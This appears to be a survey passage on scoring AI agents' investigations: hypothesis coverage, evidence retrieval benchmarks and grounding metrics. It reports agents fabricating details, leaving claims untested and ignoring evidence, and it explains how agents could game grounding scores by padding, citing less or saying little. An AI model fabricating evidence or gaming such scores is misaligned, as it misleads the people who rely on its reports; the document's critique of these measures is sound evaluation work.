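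A test from September 2026 compared agents' reports with one that human researchers had written from the same data. Its designers gave the agents the logs of a German wiki that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, and asked them to work out what had happened and why. The designers extracted 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the logs. A language model then graded how well each agent's report covered the other 38.

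Coverage counted for 70% of the score, and the quality of the report's summary counted for the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of twelve models, 51.5%, although a weaker model took over partway through some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with a ten-minute limit and 48.6% with a two-hour limit, so a low score can mean that the agent ran out of time. The findings include plain facts as well as explanations, so this is a looser measure of planning than InquiTree's.

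A total score can also hide which explanation is missing. In the wiki test, OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to attribute the swarm to an AI laboratory. This held even when the designers changed the logs to make the agents look like Anthropic's, so bias toward OpenAI does not fully explain it. The swarm's origin is one of the most important findings for an incident investigator, but with equal weights, missing it would lower the score no more than missing any other explanation.

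### From naming to testing

Agents often state a hypothesis and then do nothing with it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to discover something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

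They analysed the reasoning in a sample of 626 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment, then linked the steps into a graph of each run. A program searched the graphs for patterns such as untested claims, where a hypothesis has no link to a test, and ignored evidence, where the agent gathered a result but never used it.

Agents made untested claims in 53% of runs, and in 63% of runs in domains that called for hypotheses. They ignored some evidence in 68% of runs. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% of runs, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two agent frameworks accounted for 1.5%.

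The 68% figure is the share of runs in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. The annotation rules treat every tool output as evidence, even when there is little to learn from it, which may be why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for hypothesis-driven work (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored some evidence in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 35%, but GPT-OSS-120B left more claims untested (72% against 48%). Stronger models gather more evidence per run, so they have more opportunities to ignore some of it.

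The 26% is also ambiguous, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The ideal rate is therefore unknown, though certainly below 100%. The figure for untested claims is the most relevant to planning and the easiest to interpret, because a scientist should normally test a claim before relying on it. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

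Choosing a test that discriminates between hypotheses is harder than choosing a relevant one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) isolated this skill by giving agents a complete list of 20 candidate mechanisms for a chemical reaction, so they didn't have to come up with the hypotheses themselves. The agent had five simulated experiments to identify the true mechanism and chose the starting concentrations for each.

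In one case, two responses identified the same plausible mechanisms. One proposed limiting the reaction's starting material, which should stall the mechanism that needs an extra molecule of it but not the others. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference the experiment was meant to detect. LLM judges gave both responses full marks for recognising the hypotheses, but marked the second down for its experiment and its vague predictions.

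The same gap appeared across the ten models. Nearly all kept track of which mechanisms fitted the data, and most could explain how the mechanisms differed. They varied much more in how well they designed experiments, and models with higher design scores also identified more mechanisms correctly (rank correlation 0.92). That result is tentative because one of two independent experts agreed only moderately with the judges about the designs. *Searching for What Matters* reports a similar pattern in its own agent, which reached a precision of 0.47 and a coverage of 0.51. Most of the agent's failures came after it had found a relevant variable, when it had to establish how and under what conditions the variable mattered.

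An agent can also stick to its first idea. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* includes this failure, called anchoring, in a taxonomy of 16 reasoning failures in root-cause analysis. Some are specific to the field, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it, while others are general, such as inventing evidence or getting the order of events wrong. The taxonomy came from samples of an experiment in which six open models diagnosed simulated faults 48,000 times. GPT-5 then labelled the failures in 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked 30 of these and agreed closely.

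Anchoring was among the clearest predictors of a wrong diagnosis, along with going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to update a belief. When one of these was present, the rate of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. The study does not show whether anchoring caused the errors, because a difficult fault might make an agent more likely both to stick to its first guess and to be wrong.

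### Incomplete lists

An agent gets no credit for a good hypothesis that is missing from the reference list. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, HypoArena, to address this problem. It contains 988 cases from six fields, including biomedical science, financial analysis and accident investigation. For each case, a language model rewrote a finished document, such as an accident report, to keep the facts but remove the conclusions. The model under test must then propose hypotheses worth investigating.

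A judge model compares two sets of hypotheses for the same case twice, swapping their order, and a statistical model turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. The documents' own hypotheses are entered anonymously as one of the competing sets rather than used as an answer key. The criteria include how well each hypothesis fits the facts and, where a case allows several hypotheses, how wide a range of possibilities the set covers and whether its hypotheses really differ from one another.

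In side-by-side comparisons, the reference hypotheses ranked fourth, behind those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If Zhong and colleagues had used the reference as an answer key, they would have marked these models down for hypotheses that the judge preferred. But when the same judge scored each set separately from 1 to 5, the reference came first, with an average of 4.85. It is unclear whether the models' hypotheses were better than the experts' or only looked better side by side.

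Comparative ratings also don't measure coverage. They can show that one agent considers better hypotheses than another, but not whether either considers enough of them. An agent might win every comparison and still miss the account takeover if its competitors missed it too.

OpenHypBench uses an absolute score but still rewards hypotheses outside its planted list. When an agent proposes one, the evaluator changes the relevant variables in the hidden causal model and checks whether the outcome responds as the agent predicted. If it does, the hypothesis counts towards precision. This only works in a simulation, since a shop can't send the parcel again under different conditions. For real cases, reviewers could add good new hypotheses to the list as agents propose them, but each addition would make earlier scores out of date.

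### Justified omissions

Another objection is that an expert may be right to skip a hypothesis. An experienced investigator might go straight to the carrier log because lost parcels are the most common cause, find that the carrier has admitted the loss, and stop. Testing for a billing error would then waste time. Yet this investigator would score 20% on coverage, less than a novice who opened every file.

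Weighting by probability helps somewhat, since it reduces the penalty for skipping unlikely explanations. A more direct remedy is to count a hypothesis as dealt with if the evidence the agent has seen excludes it, even if the agent never mentioned it. The investigator would then get credit for every hypothesis the carrier's admission rules out. But the score would no longer show whether the agent thought of the alternatives, so an agent that opened the right file by chance would do just as well.

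Evaluators could also ask for a brief reason whenever an agent dismisses an explanation. This preserves the distinction, but a judge has to decide whether the reason is good, and agents trained on such a score could learn to pad their reports with stock dismissals. Even without training, a quota can lower the quality of agents' reports. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* required models to submit three hypotheses, so they came up with a second and third even when they were confident of only one. As a result, weak evidence was more common in runs that also contained a correct answer.

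### Unwritten plans

An agent may also consider a hypothesis without writing it down, and evaluators can try to infer such hypotheses from its actions. For example, an agent that opens the carrier log is probably considering a lost parcel. But this method would have wrongly credited the refund agent with considering an account takeover, because it opened the login history.

The alternative is to make the agent write its hypotheses down, which may change how it works. Zhong and colleagues let models use twelve techniques from intelligence analysis, including Heuer's. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. In several runs they inspected, the model developed many plausible hypotheses in its intermediate notes but submitted only a few. A grader who read only the final list would have underestimated what the model considered.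 A fair score therefore requires reading the whole trajectory, which takes longer.

Explicit instructions can also improve the written plan without improving the investigation. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to follow the four reasoning steps, every model's score for predictions rose. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

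## Scoring retrieval: did the agent find the evidence the verdict needs

An agent that suspects the carrier lost the parcel still has to open the carrier log. Evaluators can check whether it did more easily than they can check a plan, because software can record every page an agent opens and every record its queries return. It is harder to decide what counts as finding a piece of evidence and which pieces the verdict needed.

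### Five stages

A record can drop out of an investigation at five stages. It may not exist, perhaps because the carrier deletes its logs after 30 days. If it exists, the agent's queries may not return it. A query may return it in a list of results, but the agent never opens the record. The agent may read it in full but not use it to reach the verdict. Or the agent may use it but not cite it, so a reader can't check the reasoning.

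Evidence coverage is the share of the required evidence that survives to a given stage:

coverage at a stage = required records that reach the stage / all required records

| Stage | What a log can show | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | What the database holds | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Returned | The results of each query | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Read | Whether the full text reached the model, but not what the model took from it | At most 2 of 4 |
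| Used | Only indirect signs, such as a change of direction | At most 2 of 4 |
| Cited | The references in the report | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The agent scored 50% for opening the order history and the login history, but neither could show where the parcel went. An agent that opened only the carrier log would score 25% and know where the parcel went. Coverage therefore measures how widely an agent searched, and evaluators need a separate yes-or-no test of whether it found enough evidence to settle the case.

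### MIRAGE and its hidden evidence

The simulated shop described earlier is part of MIRAGE, a benchmark by Sakib and colleagues that is unrelated to the *Mirage* study of models that describe missing images. It has 750 tasks: 300 in the shop's back office, 300 reviewing edits to Wikipedia, and 150 moderating a copy of a Reddit-style forum. Each task has a surface context, which the agent sees at the start, and a hidden context, which it has to navigate to.

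In one shop task, the surface context is a customer's fourth complaint about receiving the wrong item, which looks like a habit of false claims. The hidden context is a supervisor's note that traces all four mistakes to a warehouse worker and tells staff to approve the refund and add $50 of credit. An agent that finds this note has almost nothing left to work out. In another task, a customer asks for a refund without giving a reason. The account's records show a password reset through a proxy server, a new shipping address in another state, and three orders in 48 hours, when the customer normally places one a month. The agent should escalate the case because a thief may be asking for the refund.

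For each task, annotators list the K pages an agent has to visit. Investigation accuracy is the share of them that it visited:

investigation accuracy = (1/K) × Σ 1[some visited page matches required page k]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent visited page k and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all K required pages. An agent that visits two of five required pages scores 40%. MIRAGE scores the decision separately. The best action scores 1, an acceptable alternative scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0. Escalating a request that the agent should have denied, for example, scores 0.8.

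Sakib and colleagues ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks, with up to 25 steps per task. Each cell below gives investigation accuracy followed by the decision score, both as percentages.

| Model | Wikipedia | Shop | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 28.6 / 48.6 | 43.3 / 54.8 | 50.9 / 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 / 62.3 | 50.7 / 54.0 | 48.7 / 70.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 / 54.9 | 32.6 / 32.4 | 54.1 / 60.0 |
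| Qwen-3 235B | 29.5 / 61.7 | 35.9 / 38.0 | 61.6 / 76.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 29.5 / 54.9 | 33.5 / 32.0 | 43.0 / 66.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 33.3 / 52.4 | 27.4 / 40.8 | 42.7 / 64.0 |
| Mistral Large | 29.5 / 41.1 | 38.8 / 43.2 | 44.5 / 73.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 29.5 / 54.9 | 39.2 / 34.0 | 44.5 / 44.0 |

Each Wikipedia task requires three or four articles, and the start page, which loads automatically, can be one of them. When it is, an agent that opens no other page scores between 25% and 33%. All eight models scored in or very near that range. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this floor and conclude that the agents rarely looked at the other articles. A simple correction would be to exclude the start page from both the required pages and the visited pages. An agent that visited the start page and one of three other required pages would then score 33% instead of 50%.

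The agents did move around the shop and the forum, but they often missed the decisive fact. In the tasks most like the refund case, a customer denies receiving a parcel recorded as delivered. Agents visited only 17.5% of the required pages in these tasks and scored 22.5% for their decisions. In forum tasks that required checking a post against its source, they visited 75% of the required pages but scored only 40.4% for their decisions. Each of these categories has only five or six tasks, so the figures are rough.

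MIRAGE also has an efficiency score, which rewards agents for finding evidence early:

efficiency = Σ 0.95^(t − 1) × I(t), over at most 25 steps

I(t) is 1 if step t lands on a required page other than the start page, 0.5 if it lands on the start page, and 0 otherwise. An agent that begins on the start page and opens the carrier log at step 2 scores 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45. If it opens the log at step 20 and visits nothing else that scores, it gets 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88.

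As written, however, the formula gives credit again for each step the agent is on the same page. An agent that spends its first two steps on the start page scores 0.5 + 0.475 = 0.975 without finding anything. This may be why the score is so uninformative on the shop tasks. Qwen-3 8B visited the fewest required pages there but had the highest efficiency, 0.97, while Gemini 3.1 Pro visited the most and scored 0.90.

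### Telling agents where to look

Low investigation scores could mean that agents can't find the evidence, or that they don't know to look for it. Sakib and colleagues tested this by adding hints to the instructions, such as "by checking the referenced user's actual comments". The changes below are averages over the eight models, in percentage points.

| | Wikipedia | Shop | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
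| Investigation accuracy | +3.2 | +16.0 | +9.0 |
| Decision score | 0.0 | +11.4 | +7.9 |

Agents could evidently find more of the evidence when given hints about where it was. In the shop domain, their decisions also improved considerably, with Qwen-3 32B's decision score rising from 32.0% to 57.2%. These gains are somewhat inflated because the study used two kinds of hint and reports the better result for each model and domain. The hints also contained keywords from the reference solution, which may have helped agents decide as well as search.

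On Wikipedia, five of the eight models made worse decisions with hints. Sakib and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to overrule a plausible first impression even when they have the evidence against it. But the hints raised investigation by only 3.2 points, and the start page largely explains the level without hints. The agents still left most of the required articles unopened, so the result is little evidence of how they would have reasoned from them.

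Some agents fabricated information they had not found. Sakib and colleagues report fabricated content in 12.6% of 2,424 trajectories, although their sampling protocol accounts for only 2,240. In the runs without hints, the rate ranged from 6.0% to 32.2% depending on the model and domain. A program extracted details such as numbers, usernames and web addresses from the agent's reasoning and searched for them in the pages it had visited and in the reference facts. This check can flag a correctly rounded number as fabricated. It can also miss a lucky guess, because any detail in the reference facts passes even if the agent never saw it.

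### Sufficient sets instead of a fixed list

In most archives, several records can establish the same fact, so a fixed list of required pages would penalise an agent that read a forwarded loss notice instead of the carrier log. Such a list works if each fact appears in only one place.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in computer security. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled attacker who stays inside a network for a long time. The benchmark contains 56 attacks reconstructed from published reports and placed among 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which come from the attacks. An agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. It searches the logs and writes a report that lists the attacker's actions and cites specific records for each.

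Suppose the attacker planted a file. The record of the file's creation identifies the program that created it only by a number, and a second record links that number to the program's name. Neither record alone shows which program created the file, but together they do. Of the actions that the complete logs can establish, 70.1% need at least two records, and 63.4% can be established by more than one set of records.

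Wang and colleagues call each sufficient set a witness. For an action q and any collection of records S,

supported(q, S) = 1 if S contains every record of at least one witness for q, and 0 otherwise.

Some witnesses must show a pattern. For example, an agent needs at least three web requests to establish one attacker's repeated contact with a server. The requests must span at least a minute, and the longest gap between them can be no more than twice the shortest. Three requests with gaps of 240 and 171 seconds qualify, because the longer gap is about 1.4 times the shorter.

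GPT-5.5's citations supported 41.4% of the actions under the witness rule. The figure rose to 50.7% when a single related record was enough for credit, so about nine percentage points came from partial evidence that didn't establish the action.

### Where the evidence goes missing

The same rule can be applied to the available logs, to the records that the agent's queries returned, and to the records its report cites. Let N be the number of actions in the attack and R the number that the available logs can establish. Let O be the number for which the agent's queries returned a witness, and K the number for which its report cites one. Then

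K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

For example, suppose an attacker took ten actions. The logs contain a witness for eight of them, the agent's queries return one for four, and its report cites one for three:

3/10 = 8/10 × 4/8 × 3/4

A second agent with the same logs might retrieve evidence for six actions but cite it for only three. Both agents cite evidence for 30% of the attack's actions, but the first needs to search better and the second needs to cite more of what it found. Neither can retrieve evidence for the two actions missing from the logs.

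Wang and colleagues ran eleven models on ten of the attacks. On average, the agents obtained enough evidence for 44.3% of the recoverable actions (O/R) and cited enough for only 25.0% (K/R). Without four older MiniMax models, these averages rise to about 57% and 36%. GPT-6 Astra did best, obtaining enough evidence for 75.5% of the actions and citing enough for 48.2%. For more than a third of the actions it had the evidence to establish, it did not cite enough of that evidence.

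Every agent must begin by running queries for the three leads, so the benchmark also has a minimum score. Wang and colleagues measured it by running only those queries. With all the logs available, the queries returned sufficient evidence for 16.4% of the recoverable actions. GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3% under the same conditions, so most of its score came from its own searches.

### A small fall in coverage

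Companies keep different logs, so Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when some are missing. In one condition, they removed the independent network logs and kept only those from the computers themselves. They then compared the reports on actions that both sets of logs could establish. Citation coverage fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%.

The counts behind this drop look much worse. There were 451 pairs of a model and an action. With all the logs, the reports supported 124 of them. With the reduced logs, they lost 44 of those and gained 37 others:

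change in coverage = (37 − 44)/451 = −1.6 points

share of supported actions lost = 44/124 = 35.5%

An investigator who needs to know which machines the attacker reached can't make up for a missing action with a different one. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's queries didn't return a witness. In the other 12, the agent retrieved the evidence but didn't cite enough of it.

Some of this turnover is probably chance, since an agent can write two different reports from the same logs. In a milder condition, Wang and colleagues kept each group of related events in the network and perimeter logs with a probability of one half, and the models lost 5 of 43 supported actions, or 12%. This is a rough guide to the effect of chance and covers only three attacks, but it suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the 35.5%.

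In one pair of runs, the agent seems to have searched in the wrong place. Both the full and the reduced logs contained the records showing which program had created a malicious file. With the full logs, the agent retrieved these records through a query about the affected computer. With the reduced logs, it queried a web-access source that was no longer available and never retrieved the records.

### Enough evidence, wrong answer

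Finding sufficient evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark that separately measures whether an agent can gather enough information, combine it into an answer, and decline to answer when there isn't enough. The agent uses a modified copy of Wikipedia to answer 200 questions, such as which compilation album contains a certain song. The questions give no clues about the chain of pages that leads to the answer, and the designers masked names in the articles so that an agent can discover each page in the chain only by visiting the one before it.

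WebDetective can credit an agent with having the necessary information even if it didn't visit every page in the reference chain. If the agent skipped a page, the evaluators ask the model separately for the missing fact and count a correct reply as having it. The agent can also take another route, such as finding the album through the band's discography instead of through the single on which the song first appeared. A judge model then tries to answer the question from the visited pages alone, and if it succeeds, the agent counts as having had enough information.

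After sorting the cases by whether the agent had enough information, Song and colleagues calculate two F1 scores. One measures how well the agent uses sufficient information, and the other how well it refuses when information is lacking. They combine them as

generation score = (F1 for refusal + F1 for use)/2 × share of questions with sufficient information

The last factor prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025, answered 50.5% of the questions correctly, but they behaved differently:

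| | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Had sufficient information | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| F1 for using it | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| F1 for refusing without it | 8.9% | 37.6% |
| Generation score | 23.2% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 found enough information slightly more often than Grok-4 but rarely declined to answer when it hadn't. A shop might prefer Grok-4, since a refund agent that declines to answer when it can't determine what happened can pass the case to a person. All 25 models in the study date from 2025, so the scores are now less useful than the method.

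Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, separate finding from reasoning by supplying the evidence. Their 235 tasks ask about scientific papers and require evidence from nine figure panels on average. Domain experts checked a graph for each task that links regions of the figures to observations, and observations to the conclusion. Evidence coverage is the average, over tasks, of

observations that the answer states / observations in the reference graph

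Eight models averaged 46.1% accuracy and 51.1% evidence coverage. When Li and colleagues gave the models the expert-written observations, accuracy rose to 73.5% overall but only to 54.8% on the hardest tasks. Missing evidence therefore explained many, but not all, of the errors.

The models also ranked differently on the two scores. MiniMax-M3 had the highest coverage, 61.5%, but was fifth in accuracy with 45.5%. GPT-5.5 was first in accuracy with 67.7%, with 58.5% coverage. On the easy tasks, the models averaged 86.9% accuracy while stating only 63.9% of the evidence.

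An average can also make partial evidence look better than it is. Li and colleagues gave the models a tool for cropping and enlarging parts of the figures. In 62.1% of the runs that used it, the model found at least one required region, but it found all of them in only 12.7%. If a conclusion needs nine observations and an agent finds each one independently with 90% probability, it will find all nine only 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time.

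### Delivered but not used

Logs give the least information about the stage between reading evidence and citing it, when the agent uses what it has read. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied this stage in *Delivered, Not Used*, looking at coding agents with memory systems, which store notes from past work and insert them into later tasks. They examined 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three memory systems in four configurations. The agents solved about 73% of the tasks with or without memory, and no configuration differed from the no-memory version by more than 0.4 points.

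For each delivered entry, a judge model reads what the agent could already see and what it did afterwards. The entry counts as acted on if the agent takes an action using details it could only have got from the entry, explicitly credits the entry for an action, or receives the entry and immediately switches to a course it recommends. General advice such as "run the tests" doesn't count without further evidence, because the agent would probably have done that anyway. The judge must read every step where the agent could have used an entry before deciding that the agent ignored it, and a program checks that the judge has read them all.

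Most of the delivered entries were irrelevant. Depending on the system, agents did not use 51.3–79.7% of the relevant ones, meaning that they didn't act on them, mention them or open a fuller version. Redundancy explains only part of this, since about half or more of the unused relevant entries contained something new to the agent. When agents did act on an entry, 51.8% of the time they first did so after the step in which it arrived, so a test of their immediate response would have missed it.

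Success rates did not show whether the memory entries that agents used helped or harmed them. Of the runs in which memory helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs in which it did harm succeeded.

These rates may not carry over to investigations, because a memory entry is optional advice, while a carrier log may be the only record that settles the case. The method also detects only use that leaves a visible trace. If the refund agent read the login history and silently concluded that nobody had hijacked the account, the judge would probably count the record as unused even though it affected the agent's reasoning.

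### Opening a page is not reading it

The retrieval scores in these benchmarks tend to give agents credit for evidence they may not have read. APTInvestBench counts a record as acquired if a query returned its identifier, even if the agent saw only a shortened preview. Wang and colleagues say that this doesn't measure attention or understanding. MIRAGE matches web addresses loosely, and its rules appear to count a visit to a general page as a visit to a specific page beneath it. An agent that opened a list of customers could get credit for opening one customer's record.

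Evaluators can avoid this by checking whether the answer states the fact, as Li and colleagues do. But then an agent gets no credit for evidence it read but didn't mention, and it can get credit for a fact it guessed. Using both scores is safer. If the agent's log shows that it opened the carrier log, and its report gives the correct date of the last scan, the agent very likely read the carrier log.

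### Errors in the required list

Someone also has to decide what evidence a verdict requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each of their graphs is only one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument. Witnesses reduce this problem, but the designers may still fail to register a valid combination of records.

In WebDetective, GPT-OSS-120B had sufficient information for 16% of the questions but answered 24% correctly. It may have guessed or remembered some answers, or the sufficiency test may have missed some of the information it had.

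Sakib and colleagues tested whether their results depended on any one required page. They removed each page from a task's list in turn, recalculated investigation accuracy, and averaged the results. The ranking of the models didn't change at all, which they take as evidence that the measure is robust. But it could not have changed. If an agent visited h of K required pages, the average after removing each page once is

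(K × h − h) / (K × (K − 1)) = h/K

which is the original score. A different check is more informative. When Sakib and colleagues added nearby relevant pages to the lists, scores rose but the ranking again stayed the same. Even so, the rankings deserve some caution, since the main results give Mistral Large an investigation accuracy of 38.8% in the shop and the robustness check gives it 17.3%.

### Indiscriminate search

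An agent can get perfect coverage by opening every record. If the shop's system contains 200 records and the agent needs four, opening them all will find those four, but evidence precision, the share of opened records that were required, will be only 2%. An agent can also raise its citation coverage by citing more records. Wang and colleagues compared agent frameworks, the software that runs the model and its tools, using the same model in each. Ref-ReAct had slightly higher citation coverage than Codex, 32.3% against 29.6%, but its reports cited 15 records for every supported action, compared with about seven for Codex, which leaves a reader about twice as many records to check per supported action.

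Opening too many pages can also keep an agent from reaching the right verdict. WebDetective tests whether a model that failed with its full search history can answer from the relevant evidence alone. On 32.9% of the questions for which GPT-5 had sufficient information, it failed with the full history but succeeded with the relevant evidence alone, apparently because of the irrelevant pages and failed attempts in that history.

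However, precision is a harsh standard for an investigation because it can penalize useful checks. For example, a careful agent opens the login history to rule out a hijacked account, which is worth doing even if the logins turn out to be normal. In the APTInvestBench runs where GPT-6 Astra found some but not all of the evidence, it typically made 14 more queries after the last one that completed a witness. Some may have been wasted, but Wang and colleagues point out that others may have tested hypotheses or corroborated earlier findings.

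Limiting an agent's steps or tokens discourages it from opening everything, but doesn't penalise each unproductive check. MIRAGE allows 25 steps, though Sakib and colleagues note that this limit may underestimate agents that investigate slowly. An evaluator could instead report coverage at several limits, which would show whether an agent finds the carrier log on its third query or its hundredth.

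## Scoring grounding: what share of the claims has no support

An agent can open every required record and still write a report full of details that appear in none of them. Coverage scores mostly miss this because they measure what the agent found. Evaluators therefore also score grounding, which is whether evidence supports the agent's claims. The usual measure is the unsupported-claim share, the fraction of the agent's checkable claims that the chosen evidence does not support.

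### From a report to a percentage

The evaluator first splits the report into single claims. "The account is nine years old and the customer has placed 60 orders" makes two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Next, the evaluator drops sentences that need no support, such as greetings and recommendations, and looks for evidence about each remaining claim. A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, contradicted if the evidence shows it to be false, and unverifiable if the evidence does neither. Then

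unsupported-claim share = (contradicted + unverifiable claims) / all checkable claims

The scoring of single claims goes back to *FActScore* (2023). Automatic scoring of citations began with ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023).

Of the refund agent's ten claims, one is contradicted and three are unverifiable, so the share without support is (1 + 3)/10 = 40%. The two parts, 10% and 30%, are worth reporting alongside the total because a contradicted claim is a known error, while an unverifiable one may turn out to be true.

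*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the same text can get different scores depending on the method used to split it into claims. A poor method can also add claims that the text never made, or miss some that it did make.

### The choice of standard

The share of unsupported claims also depends on which evidence counts as support. The evaluator might accept only the source the agent cited, anything the agent retrieved, or any evidence that exists. In the refund case, we can treat the shop's four records as all the evidence that exists. The agent opened two of them, the order history and the login history, and cited only the order history.

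| Claims in the report | Cited record | Records the agent opened | All four records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age, number of orders, price, dispatch date | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Usual device, unchanged password | Unverifiable | Supported | Supported |
| No earlier refunds | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Right item packed, right address on the label | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Supported |
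| Date of the carrier's last scan | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Contradicted |
| **Share without support** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The warehouse packed the right item, but the agent never opened the warehouse note, so its claim was a lucky guess. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer from a document collection, calls this a grounding violation and uses "factual hallucination" only for wrong answers. Its test uses questions whose answers are known to be missing from the collection, so any answer is a grounding violation, even if it is correct.

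*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied several standards of support to the same answers. The researchers collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to the companies' models directly. Only 30–46% of claims had support in the citation right after them. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the search returned. A checker that read only the nearest citation would therefore have counted more than half of the claims as unsupported.

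The claims without any support were also less accurate. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factuality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported and 3.33 for claims that relied on uncited search results. Missing evidence is therefore a stronger sign that a claim may be false than a missing citation, which is mostly an inconvenience for the reader.

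An evaluator can apply more than one standard. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its judge to decide separately whether the original citation supports each claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge may not use additional sources to make up for a bad citation.

### Citation recall and precision

When evaluators check claims against the cited sources, they usually report two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a statement.

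Suppose the refund agent cites the order history for five claims, the four that the history supports and the false one about earlier refunds. Its recall is 4/10 = 40% and its precision is 4/5 = 80%. If it also cited the order history for the other five claims, recall would stay at 40% and precision would drop to 40%.

When a statement cites several passages, Gao and colleagues join the passages and use a language model to check whether the combined text entails the statement. If it doesn't, the statement gets a recall score of zero and none of its citations count as precise. If it does, a citation counts as irrelevant only when it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it.

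For example, the agent might write that the customer placed the order from their usual device, citing the order history, the login history and the returns policy. Neither history is enough alone, but together they establish the claim, so its recall is 1. Removing either would leave the claim unsupported, so both are relevant. Removing the returns policy changes nothing, so it is irrelevant and precision is 2/3. The rule does not penalise redundancy, so if two records each prove the claim, both count as precise.

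### How the denominator misleads

A report's share of unsupported claims can fall without its reasoning improving. Suppose the refund agent cut its report to one sentence: "The request is legitimate because the account is nine years old." The account's age is supported, so a checker that treats the verdict as a recommendation rather than a claim would find no unsupported claims, even though the verdict is no better justified than before. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model may score higher if it states fewer facts or often declines to answer.

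An agent can also lower its share of unsupported claims by padding its answer. If the agent added ten obvious facts from the order history, the share would fall from 40% (4/10) to 20% (4/20). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can easily have more than 80% of their claims supported while conveying no substantial knowledge. A biography of Joe Biden that only repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would have no unsupported claims.

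Merging claims can also lower or raise the share. If the agent put its three unverifiable claims into one sentence and the evaluator counted it as one claim, two of eight claims would lack support, or 25%. If the agent instead joined each of the four unsupported claims to a different supported one, four of six claims would not be fully supported, or 67%.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to select claims before checking them. Their program never keeps two claims if one entails the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim a weight that depends on how surprising it is:

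weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given facts that are trivially true of the subject)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given such facts has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3. The program uses these weights to choose which claims to check, giving priority to informative ones. This makes padding harder, but it doesn't stop an agent from saying very little.

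Some scores count only cited claims, which lets an agent improve its score by citing less. *DREAM* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, describes two agents that cited sources for only about 5–15% of their claims but had moderately high faithfulness, about 35–55%, on the cited claims. If an agent cites sources for 10 of its 100 claims and the sources support five, it scores 50% on the cited claims, although sources support only 5% of all its claims.

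A different approach is to count the agent's opportunities to invent something. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models a short reference text and a question in three parts, some of which the text did not cover. A student might ask whether their degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their grades are good enough, while the text covers only the degree and the English score. A judge gives each part one of six verdicts:

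| Verdict | Does the text cover the part? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the text only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds something unsupported |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Doesn't answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Fills the gap |
| Refusal | Either | Declines on safety or policy grounds |

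Refusals have their own verdict because otherwise a model that refuses a lot would look careful. The unsupported-claim rate is the share of parts the evidence doesn't cover, excluding refusals, where the model made a claim anyway. Padding the answer can't lower this rate, and a model that says nothing is penalized for unnecessary withholding.

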